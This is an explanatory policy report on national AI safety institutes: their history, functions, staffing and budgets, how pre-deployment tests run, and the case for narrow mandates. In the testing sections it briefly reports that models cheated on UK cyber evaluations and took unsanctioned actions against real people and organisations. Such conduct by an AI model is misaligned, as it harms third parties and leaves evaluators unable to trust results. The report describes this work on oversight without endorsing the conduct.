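# National AI Safety Institutes: Staffing, Breadth of Mandate and the Risk of Spreading Too Thin

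## What national AI safety institutes are asked to do

National AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. More than ten governments now have one, though some call theirs a security institute, centre or office. Most cannot compel companies to act. Their staff get access to a model, often before its public release, test what it can do, and report the results to the government and the developer. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has been renamed twice.

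### Where the institutes came from

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into a permanent institute two months later (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The institute had a narrower remit than the taskforce. According to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023), it kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the science ministry remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities.

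Ministers launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there signed a declaration on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They were concerned about deliberate misuse and loss of human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives three reasons for creating a state body when companies already tested their own models. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. The department gave the institute the mission "to minimise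 surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

Other governments followed. Japan set up its institute in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, ten governments and the EU agreed to link such institutes in a network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that the Seoul Statement promised "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but did not define specific goals.

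Two of the institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, when its remit also changed. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change, but its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority for its mission.

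The latest American name follows a change in official vocabulary. In September 2026, President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable then ordered the term's use in emails, speeches and job titles. "SI" in recent US documents therefore means ordinary AI, not superhuman systems.

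### Functions, risk domains and breadth

The breadth of an institute's mandate depends on how many functions and how many risk domains it covers. Functions are the kinds of work it does: evaluation, research, standards and guidance, and international cooperation. Risk domains are the subjects in which its staff look for harm, such as cyberattack, biology, chemistry, loss of control or effects on society.

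Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026, the UK institute and the US centre jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Research is meant to produce knowledge that stays useful beyond any one model. The UK institute studied whether developers can make an openly released protein model safer by filtering its training data. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in October 2026 that the filter worked and was selective, but that it might not survive further training by a user.

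Institutes also use such experience to write standards that guide others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI, is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for evaluating uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can do on a task with a model's help than without it. Institutes also cooperate internationally, and members of their network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared evaluation practice.

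The domains vary more than the functions. In 2023 the British government listed cybercrime, biological and chemical science, disinformation, privacy, biased outputs, psychological harm, trust in institutions and loss of control. It also listed the strength of safeguards, which is better thought of as a check that applies across domains. A jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training) matters because of what the model then helps someone do.

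An institute can cover many harms but have fewer functions, or the reverse. At its founding, the British institute had a very long list of harms but left setting standards to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute. The US centre today has all four functions, but its list of harms is much shorter. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre's national-security testing to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", though the centre must also examine foreign systems for backdoors and hostile influence.

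Adding a domain to an institute's mandate usually requires new people, since someone who can design a network intrusion exercise cannot judge a cloning protocol. Adding a function tends to draw on existing staff, because the person best placed to write guidance on uplift studies is probably also the person who should be running one. Whether an institute can take on either depends on its capacity, meaning the work it can do well with the staff, skills, money, computing power and model access it has.

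### A pre-deployment test, step by step

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. In October 2024 the American and British institutes, then known as US AISI and UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model is long out of date, but their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) clearly shows the order of the work.

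Testing a model starts with an access agreement, and its terms matter a great deal. The US institute had signed one with Anthropic that August. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also wants guarantees that the company will not log the tests, and it gives each company and each exercise a code name. This work requires negotiators and lawyers who know some engineering, as well as information-security staff.

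The institute then needs a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and where the AI would help. This shapes the tests. If the feared attacker is a novice, for example, the test prompts should read like a novice's. For cyberattacks, the British team had listed nine relevant skills, from finding a software flaw to carrying out a long attack, and it tested Sonnet on six of them. People who are good at threat modelling have practical experience of the subject, and they often need security clearance to see intelligence on real attackers.

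Someone then has to write the tasks. The British cyber suite contained 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which an AI agent must break into a target system and find a hidden string of text. Fifteen came from a public competition. Offensive-security experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately, partly to keep the answers out of the model's training data. Reviewers rated each task by the human skill it required, and an in-house researcher checked the ratings for consistency.

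On the British tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the new model solved 36%, against 29% for the best model used for comparison. The American team used Cybench, a ready-made public set of 40 challenges, and there the new model scored slightly lower than the comparison model, at 32.5% against 35%. There were so few tasks that each gap amounts to a single challenge. Firmer results require more tasks, and experts need a long time to build good ones.

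Running the tests is mostly software engineering. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model proposes a command, and the program executes it in an isolated virtual environment and returns the output. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. Before the full run, the two teams ran a separate development set, read the logs, and fixed prompts and environments. Bugs still appeared afterwards, including a tool that kept timing out. For the cyber results above, a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

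This step has since become more dangerous. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. The institute changed its protocols as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Institutes now need engineers who can securely contain a capable agent as much as they need engineers who can write the tests.

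Grading requires human work even in cyber tests, where the agent either finds the flag or does not. Staff corrected answers by hand when the model had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format. They also gave hints on some failed tasks to learn how little human help the model needed. Open-ended questions in biology or chemistry take more work to grade. Domain experts write a scoring guide, a second language model applies it, and human experts' scores are used to calibrate that model's scores. By July 2026, UK AISI had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag is now weak evidence of ability until someone has checked how the agent got it.

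The final step is reporting the results. The two institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October and published the full report on 19 November. The report needed statisticians to calculate error margins for small samples, and people who could judge what was safe to publish; the British institute withheld all its biology findings. The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release.

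Staff do most of their work before the model arrives. The British team writes, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report in advance, a practice it likens to preregistering scientific studies. The team estimated in 2024 that, once the model arrives, a light automated test takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Closer manual testing takes another one to two weeks, and a deep assessment with full expert probing can take several weeks.

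An institute therefore has to fund its work in a domain even in months when it has no new model to test there. Tests also become too easy as models improve, so specialists have to build new tasks after each jump in ability. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one model had completed expert-level tasks. By spring 2026 the institute was testing models on simulated attacks across whole networks, and some could complete one from start to finish.

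### Voluntary access, and the difference from a regulator

No law obliged Anthropic to hand over its model. Under voluntary access, a developer agrees to give an institute access and can in principle withdraw it. The British arrangement goes back to a testing agreement at Bletchley. By May 2024, UK AISI had tested a frontier model before its deployment and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. But journalists reported that spring that companies had failed to give the access they had promised. Araujo and colleagues note that the institute denied this.

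They suggest that companies cooperate partly because they expect governments to impose something stricter if they refuse. Developers also benefit because state testers can draw on security knowledge that private evaluators lack, and companies can fix weak safeguards before launch.

The American centre's access to models has widened on the same basis. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

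A regulator can demand information, set binding rules and penalise those who break them. The British government said from the start that its institute is "not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The European Union's AI Office, as CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out, enforces the EU's AI Act, a binding law, while also doing much of what the national institutes do. Being a regulator also affects workload. A regulator can compel companies to cooperate, but it has to carry out its legal duties whether or not it has the staff. An institute that depends on goodwill has to spend time keeping companies willing, though it can choose what to test, within limits.

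### The "first wave" of 2024 and what has changed since

The best-known attempt to classify these bodies is a study by Araujo and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The study, which describes the field as it stood in 2024, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with common traits. All three were technical bodies inside government that focused on the safety of advanced AI, left the rest of AI policy to others, and had no regulatory powers. Evaluation was their main work, alongside research, standards and cooperation.

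The authors thought the narrowness was a strength because small, expert bodies with few administrative duties could keep up with a fast-moving field and avoid political friction. They also recorded critics' complaints that the institutes specialised too much and neglected fairness or competitiveness, that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and that they were too close to industry.

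Jobs differed even within the group. Only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The Japanese institute planned to survey methods and help write standards, drawing on tests from abroad, and had said it would do no research and development itself. The study treated the EU's AI Office separately because of its regulatory role, and found too little information to place Singapore and Canada firmly. It suggested that France might be the start of a second wave with more interest in innovation.

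Two years later, the British and American bodies still have no regulatory powers, but "limited" is a less accurate description of their mandates, especially in the United States. CAISI's tasks now include assessing the state of international competition in AI and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March include supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy.

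CAISSI has also moved closer to politics. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two White House officials had already been helping to manage the centre for about six months.

The British institute, by contrast, has expanded mostly by subject. Since late 2025 it has published work on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fraud, workplace productivity and chatbots' tendency to flatter users, alongside its cyber and biology testing. In October 2026 it also set out which technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, which is close to the standards work it once left to others.

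## Staff, budgets and mandates compared

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million per financial year. The US centre carries out the same four functions on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Figures for the other institutes are older and less complete. Most of those below come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which the think tank CFG compiled from desk research and interviews around September 2024, when many institutes were still setting up. The entries for South Korea, India and Australia, and for the current French and Canadian arrangements, are based on government announcements from 2024 and 2025. A dash means this comparison has no figure, though the government may have published one.

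| Institute, date of figures | Host body | Legal basis | Staff | Budget | Functions | Risk domains | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cabinet Office (move announced July 2026) | Administrative; part of a department | Over 100 technical; total – | £66m a year | Evaluation, research, standards, cooperation | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control, influence on people, effects on society | None; voluntary access |
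| US CAISSI, 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Administrative | – | $10m a year | Evaluation, research, standards, cooperation | Cyber, biology, chemistry; backdoors and hostile influence in foreign systems | None; voluntary access |
| EU AI Office, 2024 | European Commission (DG Connect) | Commission decision; AI Act | Over 140 planned for the whole office; safety unit – | €46.5m set-up funding | Regulation, evaluation, standards, cooperation | "Systemic" risks of general-purpose models | Enforces the AI Act |
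| Japan, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Administrative | – | – | Evaluation methods, standards, cooperation | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control | None |
| South Korea, 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Administrative at founding; later the AI Basic Act | – | – | Evaluation, research, cooperation | – | None |
| Singapore, 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, under the media and communications authority | Designation of an existing centre | – | S$50m set-up grant (2022) | Evaluation, research | Model safety, origin of AI-made content | None |
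| Canada, 2024 | Federal innovation department | Administrative | – | C$50m over five years | Research, cooperation | – | None |
| France, 2024–25 | Existing state bodies, under joint steering | Administrative; no new legal body | – | – | Evaluation, research | – | None |
| India, 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, in the IT ministry | Administrative | – | – | Research, standards | – | None |
| Australia, 2025 | Federal industry department | Administrative | – | A$29.9m announced | Evaluation, advice to government, cooperation | – | None |

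### Which department hosts the UK institute

The UK institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until summer 2026. The government broke up DSIT in July, and the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* announced that the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector.

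In October the AI Security Institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent, although by then the institute was issuing announcements jointly with its new host, including the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Ministers could move the institute this easily because it seems to have no separate legal existence. DSIT's (2026) statement on who answers for its spending lists the department's agencies and public bodies, and the institute is not among them. Most public bodies on such a list have their own board and an accounting officer, a named official who answers to Parliament for the money, but a directorate has neither. The department's permanent secretary answers for a directorate's spending, and the directorate does not normally publish its own accounts.

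The American centre is in a similar position, since the Commerce Department founded and later renamed it by administrative decision. By contrast, the EU's AI Office has duties under the AI Act that only EU legislators can remove. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for a safety institute. A statute protects an institute from sudden reorganisation, but it makes the mandate harder to narrow if the work outgrows the staff.

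### How governments have organised the work

Britain hired its own large team of researchers and engineers into one organisation, UK AISI, which describes itself as "like a startup in the government". Separate teams handle policy, operations and strategy. The chief technology officer and the chief scientist both worked at OpenAI, and the interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Because all these people work for one employer, UK AISI can move an engineer from a cyber test to a study of safeguards within days. Britain started from scratch but initially hired quickly. CFG counts 81 days from the founding of the original taskforce to its first progress report, by which time it had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies.

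The US centre is a small body inside NIST, a standards agency with long experience of measurement and close ties to industry. A method that works in the centre's tests can therefore become national guidance without changing agencies. The centre's weakness is its funding, which CFG warned in 2024 depended on yearly allocations from Congress. Its budget for 2024/25 was $10 million, the same sum the Associated Press reported in November 2026. Its place in government is also less clear than the table suggests, because its officials have recently begun reporting informally to the White House as well.

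Japan's institute is a cross-ministry secretariat. Its office is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, but it serves many ministries and draws on several state research organisations. Its main job is to gather methods and get the government to agree on them, which takes fewer engineers than running tests and more people who know how each ministry works. Press reports have since described a plan to enlarge the institute. The table counts only staff in post, so it leaves out the hiring target.

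**A federation of existing laboratories.** France first assigned AI evaluation to Inria, its national computer science institute, and LNE, its national testing laboratory. In January 2025 the government joined them with the state cybersecurity agency and a digital expertise unit under the name INESIA, without creating a new legal body. India announced a "hub and spoke" design the same month, in which a small centre in the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, coordinates work at universities and research institutes. A federation gets experienced specialists quickly because its member organisations already employ them, but for the same reason its coordinators have less control over the specialists' day-to-day work.

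**A unit within a regulator.** The European Commission designed its AI Office around the AI Act and later gave it the duties of a safety institute. The office has a unit for AI safety, alongside units for regulation, innovation and other policy. CFG found that, more than 100 days after its launch, the office had appointed neither a head for that unit nor a chief scientist. The US institute took 74 days to hire Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety. The delay dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about the unit today, but it suggests that a regulator may hire first for work with legal deadlines.

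The remaining four institutes have mixed designs. Singapore and South Korea each built on a single research organisation, which gave them premises and staff from the start. Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model (deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses) by the time of CFG's survey. Canada's government runs a small institute, with much of the research done through its National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. Australia, like Britain, placed its institute inside a government department, but Australia's is much smaller.

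### Why the figures resist comparison

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. This is somewhat less than the American $10 million because the Canadian dollar is weaker. New bodies tend to spend little while they are hiring and more once they are running, so spending was probably below the average in the first year and will be above it in the last.

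Confusing total and annual funding can produce large errors. CFG's summary says the UK had "£100 million secured until 2030". A reader who spread that over the six financial years from 2024/25 would get less than £17 million a year, about a quarter of the institute's actual annual budget. Further down, the survey explains that the £100 million was an initial investment, and that the government had separately promised to hold annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030.

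Set-up grants are an even worse guide to what an institute costs to run. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre received its S$50 million two years before it became the national safety institute, and CFG could not establish how much was left. The Commission reallocated the EU's €46.5 million from existing budgets. The table excludes the additional £120 million for the UK institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) because it is also a lump sum, not an annual rate.

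A budget can also include money that the institute does not spend on its own staff. The UK institute can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. A grant may fund excellent research, but the people who do it cannot test a new model at short notice. This matters even more for Canada, where outside researchers are central to its institute's design.

Some resources don't appear in an institute's budget. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which is more than 20 times its yearly funding. An institute that had to rent the same computing power would have a larger budget but be no more capable. The British government is also paying for a separate £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. Some of the lab's expertise will surely be useful to the institute.

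Headcounts are also hard to compare, first because it is unclear whom to include. The UK institute's chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The acting director of the US centre also heads NIST, which is already a full-time job. Secondments (temporary loans of staff from universities, companies or other agencies) raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ten researchers who are each on loan for two days a week would appear as ten people on a staff list but fill only four full-time posts. A federation or cross-ministry body, which borrows most of its people, could honestly report very different totals depending on how it counts them.

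Headcounts are also hard to compare because they cover different kinds of staff. The Commission said in 2024 that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people, which is more than the UK's count of technical staff. But the 140 included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, many of them there to apply the AI Act. The comparable figure would be the number of researchers and engineers in the office's safety unit. The UK has the opposite gap, because UK AISI reports its number of technical staff but not its total.

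Even the best-documented staffing figure is vague. UK AISI gave "100+" technical staff in June 2026, DSIT (2026) reported over 100 in its annual report in July, and in October the AI minister spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The institute describes itself as "scaling quickly" and may well have grown during those months, but nobody could tell from figures that give only a minimum.

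### Staff per function

Roughly, 100 technical staff split evenly among four functions would put 25 on each. UK AISI also lists seven research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether models behave as intended), control of models that don't behave as intended, autonomy, influence on people, and the resilience of society. An even split across these areas would put about 14 people on each. The list gives only examples and leaves out the institute's work in biology and chemistry, so dividing staff across a complete list would make the teams smaller still.

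Fourteen people can run a serious programme in one domain, covering the threat modelling, task writing, engineering and grading that a pre-deployment test requires, with a few left over for research. They can't do much of that if several of them spend their week on something else, and the institute has plenty of other work. A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that it coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the current name of the institutes' network, and has cooperation agreements with the American and Singaporean institutes. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer. Since October the institute has also been working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, although incident response does not clearly belong to any of the four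 functions.

The American centre has the same number of functions but far less money. As an illustration, if it spent its $10 million budget in the British proportions, it could support about 12 technical staff, or three per function. Its real headcount may differ because it may borrow people, pay them less or make fewer grants. Still, a team of three could not carry out every step of a test in even one domain without help from the other functions. A centre of this size has to share its specialists between functions, contract work out, or leave parts of its mandate mostly undone.

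Averages like these probably understate what a small institute can do, because the same specialist can serve several functions. But a specialist can rarely cover a second domain, so staff per domain would better show whether an institute is overstretched. UK AISI and the American centre publicly describe their domains, but their published staff totals are not broken down by domain.

These calculations do not measure quality, and neither do counts of output. DSIT reported that the UK institute had tested more than 30 models by July 2026. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. These counts are not directly comparable, because a single model may go through several evaluations and some evaluations take far more work than others. They therefore do not show that the US centre did more with an eighth of the money.

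The judgement of people who have dealt with an institute is better evidence, though there is little of it. Some AI companies told CFG in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, rather than because it was first, though CFG calls this anecdotal. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, concluded that the UK institute had built world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group also criticised the UK institute's dependence on voluntary cooperation from companies and its lack of connection to regulatory action, problems that more staff would not fix.

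## The case for a narrow mandate

Several supporters of AI safety institutes would rather an understaffed institute give up some of its duties than do a little of everything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the UK institute "must avoid overstretching its technical staff, its most critical asset". They don't want it to become a research funder or to lead the use of AI in public services. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger American centre, but still one with a "clear mandate focused on large-scale AI risks".

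### How small a team can be

The case for a narrow mandate depends on the claim that a team below some minimum size produces almost nothing a minister or developer could rely on. If useful output were simply proportional to team size, a staff split into 20 tiny programmes would produce as much as the same staff split into four larger ones.

Model testing plausibly requires several people for each domain. A pre-deployment test in one domain needs somebody who knows how real attackers work, somebody to write the tasks, an engineer to run and contain the agent, and somebody who can interpret results from small samples. A versatile person can do two of these jobs, but she can't check her own work. Developers choose their own release dates, so a test can't wait until the institute's only virologist is back from leave. If she resigns, the institute can't test in her domain until it has hired and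 vetted a replacement.

A domain probably needs at least four people, and five or six would be safer. This is only an estimate from the list of jobs, and a team with good contractors might manage with fewer.

An institute with 30 technical staff, four functions and five risk domains would have 1.5 people for each of its 20 combinations of function and domain, which is below the minimum. If it kept only evaluation and research, and only in cyber and biology, it would have four combinations and 7.5 people for each, which is above the minimum.

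The UK institute gives 100 as its minimum number of technical staff. With that many, the broad plan would have five people for each combination of function and domain, which is just enough. The US institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. A staff of that size would have about one person per combination if it covered four functions and the three domains the centre now names for its national-security testing.

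Specialists who cover several combinations also lose time moving between them. Suppose a biologist works 44 weeks a year and needs two days to get back into each new task. If she changes task every two weeks, she loses almost nine weeks, a fifth of her year. With only five changes a year, she loses two weeks. The two days are a guess, and some people switch more easily than others. Urgent work can also interrupt a whole institute. After agents misbehaved in a cyber test, the UK institute committed several teams to improving security and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations from August until about the start of October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

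### What thirty people can test

In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, says her great worry is that AI moves faster than the governments that must deal with it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, counted four models released by Google in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that pace, Google alone would release about 30 models a year. Even if it released half as many and no other company released any, an institute would still have 15 models a year to test.

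The UK institute's 2024 estimates of one to two weeks for a light test and several weeks for a deep one are in calendar weeks, so the work involved also depends on how many people each test needs. The table compares one evaluation team from each version of the institute. It assumes that a light test in one domain takes two people a week and a half, or three person-weeks, and that a deep test takes five people four weeks, or 20 person-weeks. It also assumes that each person works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them building new tasks, because the old ones become too easy for newer models.

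| One evaluation team, one domain | Four functions, five domains | Two functions, two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Person-weeks a year | 66 | 330 |
| Person-weeks left for testing | 33 | 165 |
| Deep tests, if it does no light ones | 1 or 2 | 8 |
| If it does light tests first | 11 light, none deep | 15 light, 6 deep |

The broad institute's team can't give every Google model even a light test. A deep test would take its 1.5 people about 13 weeks, and the developer would probably release the model long before they finished. The narrow institute's team can test all 15 models lightly and six of them deeply, but it too will have to leave some out once OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies also release models.

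These results depend on the assumptions. AI agents can now do much of the engineering. If they halved the work in a deep test, the broad institute's team could complete three tests a year and the narrow institute's team 16, so the latter would keep its fivefold advantage.

The US centre's budget also appears too small for its mandate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out every AI-readiness task in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, while other accounts put it at $10 million. The think tank concludes that the centre needs more money, but until the money arrives, the shortfall is a good reason to drop tasks.

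### Severe risks first

An institute that has to drop some domains needs a reason for choosing which to keep. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the Biden administration's idea of AI safety had been "hopelessly broad". It ranged from algorithmic bias and misinformation to catastrophic risks, and Ball thought this breadth had made an effective agenda impossible and the subject polarising. He wanted the institute to keep testing for severe harms such as biological attacks and large cyberattacks, since measuring them is "obviously a government function".

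According to Ball, the institute had done little work on bias or misinformation, and its staff worried mainly about catastrophic risks. Yet many people in Washington believed its purpose was to make AI "woke". A broad definition of its role was hurting the institute politically, even though it was not doing the broader work.

Ball wanted it to broaden its work eventually. He thought that with more time and money it could develop tools to help organizations such as hospitals judge how reliably an AI system does routine paperwork. A reader from Australia disagreed in the comments, writing that "focused orgs are more likely to succeed at their tasks". The reader would leave most such testing to existing regulators, except in industries critical to national security.

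Secrecy is another reason to start with severe risks. Universities and charities can study bias in public, but they can't easily get the classified information needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that only the federal government can comprehensively assess what AI systems could do in this area. But its list of jobs for the federal government alone also includes buying AI for federal agencies and getting them to use it. Even when only the government can do a job, its testing institute may not be the right part of government to do it.

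Araujo and colleagues think agencies that already oversee a sector will handle AI in that sector better than a safety institute would, and that overall AI policy belongs with a ministry or a group of agencies. That would leave the institute to work on making advanced models safe, which is urgent and affects everything the other agencies do.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn about bureaucracy. Bodies that allocate budgets or distribute benefits need procedures to show that they act fairly, and these procedures slow everything down. The UK institute has already taken on some of this burden by awarding research grants, which also brings it close to the funding role they want it to avoid.

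A wide mandate can also contain conflicting goals. CFG notes that the EU's AI Office and Singapore's centre have to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. Testers in such a body may be tempted to soften a result that would embarrass colleagues promoting the same technology.

### From safety to security in the UK

The UK has made the best-known attempt to narrow an institute's remit. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the UK institute a long list of harms that included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The department also suggested research on finding bias in training data, and it expected the list to grow with the institute.

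Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release accompanying his speech, the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Only bias was a real cut, because the 2023 list had not included freedom of speech. The department had, however, wanted tests of whether models could help with large disinformation campaigns.

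Kyle added more to the institute's mandate than he removed. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes that AI makes easier, including fraud and producing child sexual abuse images. The institute would assess the dual-use scientific abilities of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, and to share the results with allies but not the public.

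In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the institute should focus on security. He thought the public expected this, and he did not want its scientists deciding what counts as bias, which he saw as a job for politicians. He also said the danger was growing: models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. He added that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

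Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was addressing bias through other efforts. It was funding technical and social remedies for discrimination through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, and it had separate work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy. Responding to the February announcement in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms left out.

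Kyle did not mention workload in either the speech or the letter. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the new name as a better reflection of "the priorities they have always focussed on". If the institute did always focus on security, few people can have been working on bias, and dropping it freed very little time; otherwise, the institute gave up work that the government had promised.

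The AI Security Institute's remit seems to have changed more than it shrank. The institute kept its functions, dropped bias from its remit, and added fraud and child sexual abuse material. It also kept some of its work on society. For example, its website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people.

The usual arguments for a narrow mandate also make the additions hard to justify. Fraud and child sexual abuse do terrible harm, but the police and the Home Office already work on both, and neither is the kind of sudden catastrophe Ball had in mind. A defender could reply that the institute's existing skills carry over, because criminals use the same models and jailbreaks as other attackers.

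Outside observers interpreted the new name differently. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", because safety covers harm in general while security usually implies an attacker. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* suggests that ministers may have wanted to shift from existential risk to more ordinary, urgent dangers. Neither interpretation fits Kyle's speech very well. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", even with no attacker involved, and he kept the subject in the remit.

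### Specialists, shared tools and unlisted risks

An institute mostly can't move its staff from one subject to another, although the division of 30 people into equal teams assumes it can. NIST describes the US centre's teams as small and lists software engineers, research scientists, experts in cyber and biological security, and measurement scientists among their members. If an institute closes its work on persuasion, it saves some salaries, but the psychologists who did that work can't start testing models for help with pathogens. The institute has to hire biologists, and it has lost a team that took years to build. The case for a narrow mandate is therefore stronger for a new institute than for an established one that would have to let specialists go.

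Shared tools also reduce the narrow institute's advantage. The UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations, Inspect, works across domains, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Suppose 10 of the 30 staff build and maintain shared tools like this, while the other 20 specialise by domain and do whatever evaluation, research or standards work their subject needs. An institute covering five domains would then have four specialists in each, and one covering two domains would have ten in each. The narrow institute's advantage falls from five times to two and a half, and the broad one just reaches the minimum team size, with nobody to spare when a specialist leaves.

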